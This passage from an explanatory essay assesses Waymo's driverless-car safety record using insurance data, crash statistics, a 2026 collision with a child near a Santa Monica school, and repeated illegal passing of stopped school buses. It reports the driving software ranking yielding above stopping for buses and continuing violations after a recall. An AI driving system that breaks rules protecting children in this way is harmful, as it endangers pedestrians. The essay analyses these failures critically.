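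The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims covering 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Excluding bad drivers is harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or distracted. But suppose a sober, attentive driver has only a quarter as many serious crashes as the average driver. The expected number over Waymo's mileage would then fall from 58 to about 15, still five times the 3 its cars had. That 3 may rise slightly, since Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

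Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that airbags also go off much less often, whether or not anyone is on board. But the empty miles still expose pedestrians to an extra car. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, and each ride replaced a trip in somebody's own car, those trips would have injured pedestrians in about 46 crashes instead of 93. Waymo's 7 such crashes would be 85 per cent fewer than 46.

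According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and minor incidents. Infobae also cites 797 crashes that Waymo reported to the government in six months, a count that includes any physical contact. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Koopman's warning is more persuasive when applied to misconduct that causes no crash.

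Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), takes the opposite side in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. He is right about the double standard, but it is partly justified, because a company can fix a known fault in every car and nobody can do that for human drivers.

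### Deaths and serious injuries

The statistics can't yet show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. At the American average of roughly one death per 100 million miles, there would be about 2.7 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. A fleet no safer than average would have about a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to tell, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

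People have died or been seriously injured in crashes involving Waymo's cars. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's article on the company's record, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road. Another car then hit him, and its driver fled. The motorcyclist died.

In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into an oncoming Waymo car, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Miami Beach the same month, a driver making a U-turn seriously injured a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo car, according to Waymo's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In November, a car that police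 think may have been speeding hit a Waymo car stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record.

In the last three cases, another driver caused the initial harm, and in the first, the motorcyclist hit the Waymo car from behind. However, several of these accounts come from Waymo, and some leave out whether the car had braked suddenly. The worst injuries that driverless cars or test cars are known to have caused to pedestrians are still those of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, and the woman a Cruise taxi dragged in 2023.

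### What is known about other companies

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for most other companies. They must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars have driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that a person would typically report to the police, but it couldn't tell whether those numbers were high or low.

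Researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that companies have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. But these comparisons can be misleading if they are used to rank companies by safety. In Waymo's figures, rear-end crashes make up 48 per cent of its own injury crashes, but only 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers. Waymo still has fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than expected of human drivers. They make up a larger share because Waymo's rates for other kinds of crash are even further below the human rates.

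Tesla and the large Chinese operators don't appear to have published figures that outsiders could check as they can Waymo's. Waymo's record can't be used to judge how safe those companies' cars are.

### The child in Santa Monica

During morning drop-off on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat hit a child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the car was within two blocks of the school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV.

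This case is very close to the guiding example of the small figure. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its software detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked hard, cutting the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The child stood up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries. Firefighters examined and released the child, according to the Los Angeles Times. *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* (Thubron) reports that Waymo called the emergency services, and that the car pulled over and stayed until police allowed it to leave.

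Waymo added that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's reference driver model, which the company calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It simulates a sober driver who is already looking in the right direction. The driver expects other people to carry on as they were, and begins to react when the evidence contradicts that expectation. The reaction takes longer when the evidence builds up slowly, as when a car drifts out of its lane, than when somebody suddenly runs out. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real crashes and near misses. The model then calculates when the driver brakes or steers and how fast the car is going at impact.

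The model is a tougher standard than the average driver. In a 2022 study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed 16 situations from fatal crashes and put both the model and Waymo's software in the place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the collisions and the software avoided 12.

Waymo's speeds for the Santa Monica collision also imply that the human driver in its model reacts quickly. If both the car and the modeled driver brake at 7 m/s², the driver must have started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the car. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to start braking, the delay assumed earlier for people, would have hit the child at the full 17 mph.

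But the comparison seems to start both drivers at 17 mph, so it tests their reactions and not how fast they would choose to drive past a school. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* raises this objection. A human driver would know that children near a school may run out and that a double-parked SUV can hide them, and might already have slowed down.

The stopping-distance formula shows how much that could matter. If the driverless car needed 0.3 seconds to begin braking, then the child appeared about 5.9 metres ahead and the model driver's delay was about 0.6 seconds. The table uses the same figures and varies only the approach speed.

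| Speed of approach | Driverless car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 6 mph | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short | Hits the child at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.2 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |

On these assumptions, a person with slower reactions would have avoided the child by driving at 12 mph, and the driverless car would have needed to go only 2 mph slower than it did. Driving at 12 mph instead of 17 adds between five and six seconds per 100 metres. The figures are rough, because the real reaction delays and braking are unknown and a slower car would have reached the SUV at a different moment. But they show that Waymo can be right about the car's reactions and its critics can also be right that the car was going too fast.

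It is unclear whether a typical driver would have chosen 12 mph. California's usual limit beside a school is 25 mph when children are present, although cities can lower it to 15. Given how many people speed, plenty of drivers would probably have passed that SUV faster than the Waymo car. A careful driver might not have, and UN rules will judge driverless cars against a competent and careful driver.

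NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, five days after the collision. It is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, including whether it kept to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the collision. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced an outcome. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters article published in Claims Journal in November, mentions the investigation but reports no outcome.

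### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars have broken this rule repeatedly, and in the cases where the cause is known, the software had detected the bus.

In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around the front of a stopped bus as students got off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

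By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 violations. In one, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Topka (2025), of NHTSA, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. The district was still making the request in January.

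Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on to make room.

Two sensible rules conflicted here, and the software ranked them in the wrong order. To remedy this, Waymo stopped the car from putting the duty to make way above the duty to stay still for the bus. Engineers who had explicitly ranked both rules might have caught the error, but only if they had foreseen that the software would misidentify a bus unloading children as one waiting to pass.

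Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed the recall in December. The company said no collisions had occurred and that it knew of 12 citations. The violations continued. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23, and Atlanta schools had recorded nine since the previous May, as Blad reports.

One later violation had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

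People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed that bus. The driverless car had followed the rule when human drivers around it didn't, until a remote worker told it that the rule didn't apply. But Waymo designed a system in which one mistaken answer could override the evidence from the car's own sensors. It would be safer for the car to wait until the bus's lights go off and its stop arm folds in, whatever the remote worker answers.

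Human drivers often break the rule against passing stopped school buses. A national association of school transport officials, which surveys bus drivers, estimates that Americans do so roughly 40 million times in a school year. Waymo said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so its cars may well break the rule less often than people do. Its safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

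In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that opening an inquiry is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation usually requires a bus with a camera or a police officer nearby.

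### One mistake in every car

The first known violation from the August software happened on 22 September 2025, and the last cars received the fix eight weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo estimates that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so the fleet drove almost 19 lifetimes' worth of miles before every car had the fix.

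Human drivers make mistakes more independently of one another than cars that share software do. Suppose each of 3,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of illegally passing a school bus on a given morning. About three will do it, and there will hardly ever be more than ten. Suppose instead that 3,000 cars share software that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each morning, and that a failure affects every car. The average is still three violations a morning, but there are none on almost every morning and 3,000 on about one morning in a thousand. Real faults seldom affect every car at once, and Waymo's didn't, but its school-bus violations came in a cluster because its cars share software.

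Shared software has produced other faults of this kind. In May 2026 Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA records that another recall that year covered cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stood still at intersections.

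The same property makes repairs much faster. Waymo took 12 days to install its first school-bus fix in every car, while campaigns against drink-driving have been running for decades. But a company also has to find the right fix, and the violations in Austin and Atlanta show that an update can reach every car without solving the problem.

On the evidence so far, a pedestrian is safer near a Waymo car than near an average human driver. It is harder to establish whether the car also behaves better, because crash records leave out most bad conduct. A car can speed past a school every morning for years without hitting a child. The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they would not have changed the figures in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

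Companies already hold data that would help answer this question. Waymo could publish how fast its cars pass schools at drop-off time, how often they yield to people waiting at crosswalks, and how many stopped school buses they have met and how many of those they passed. Researchers would then need roadside cameras to measure how human drivers behave at the same places.
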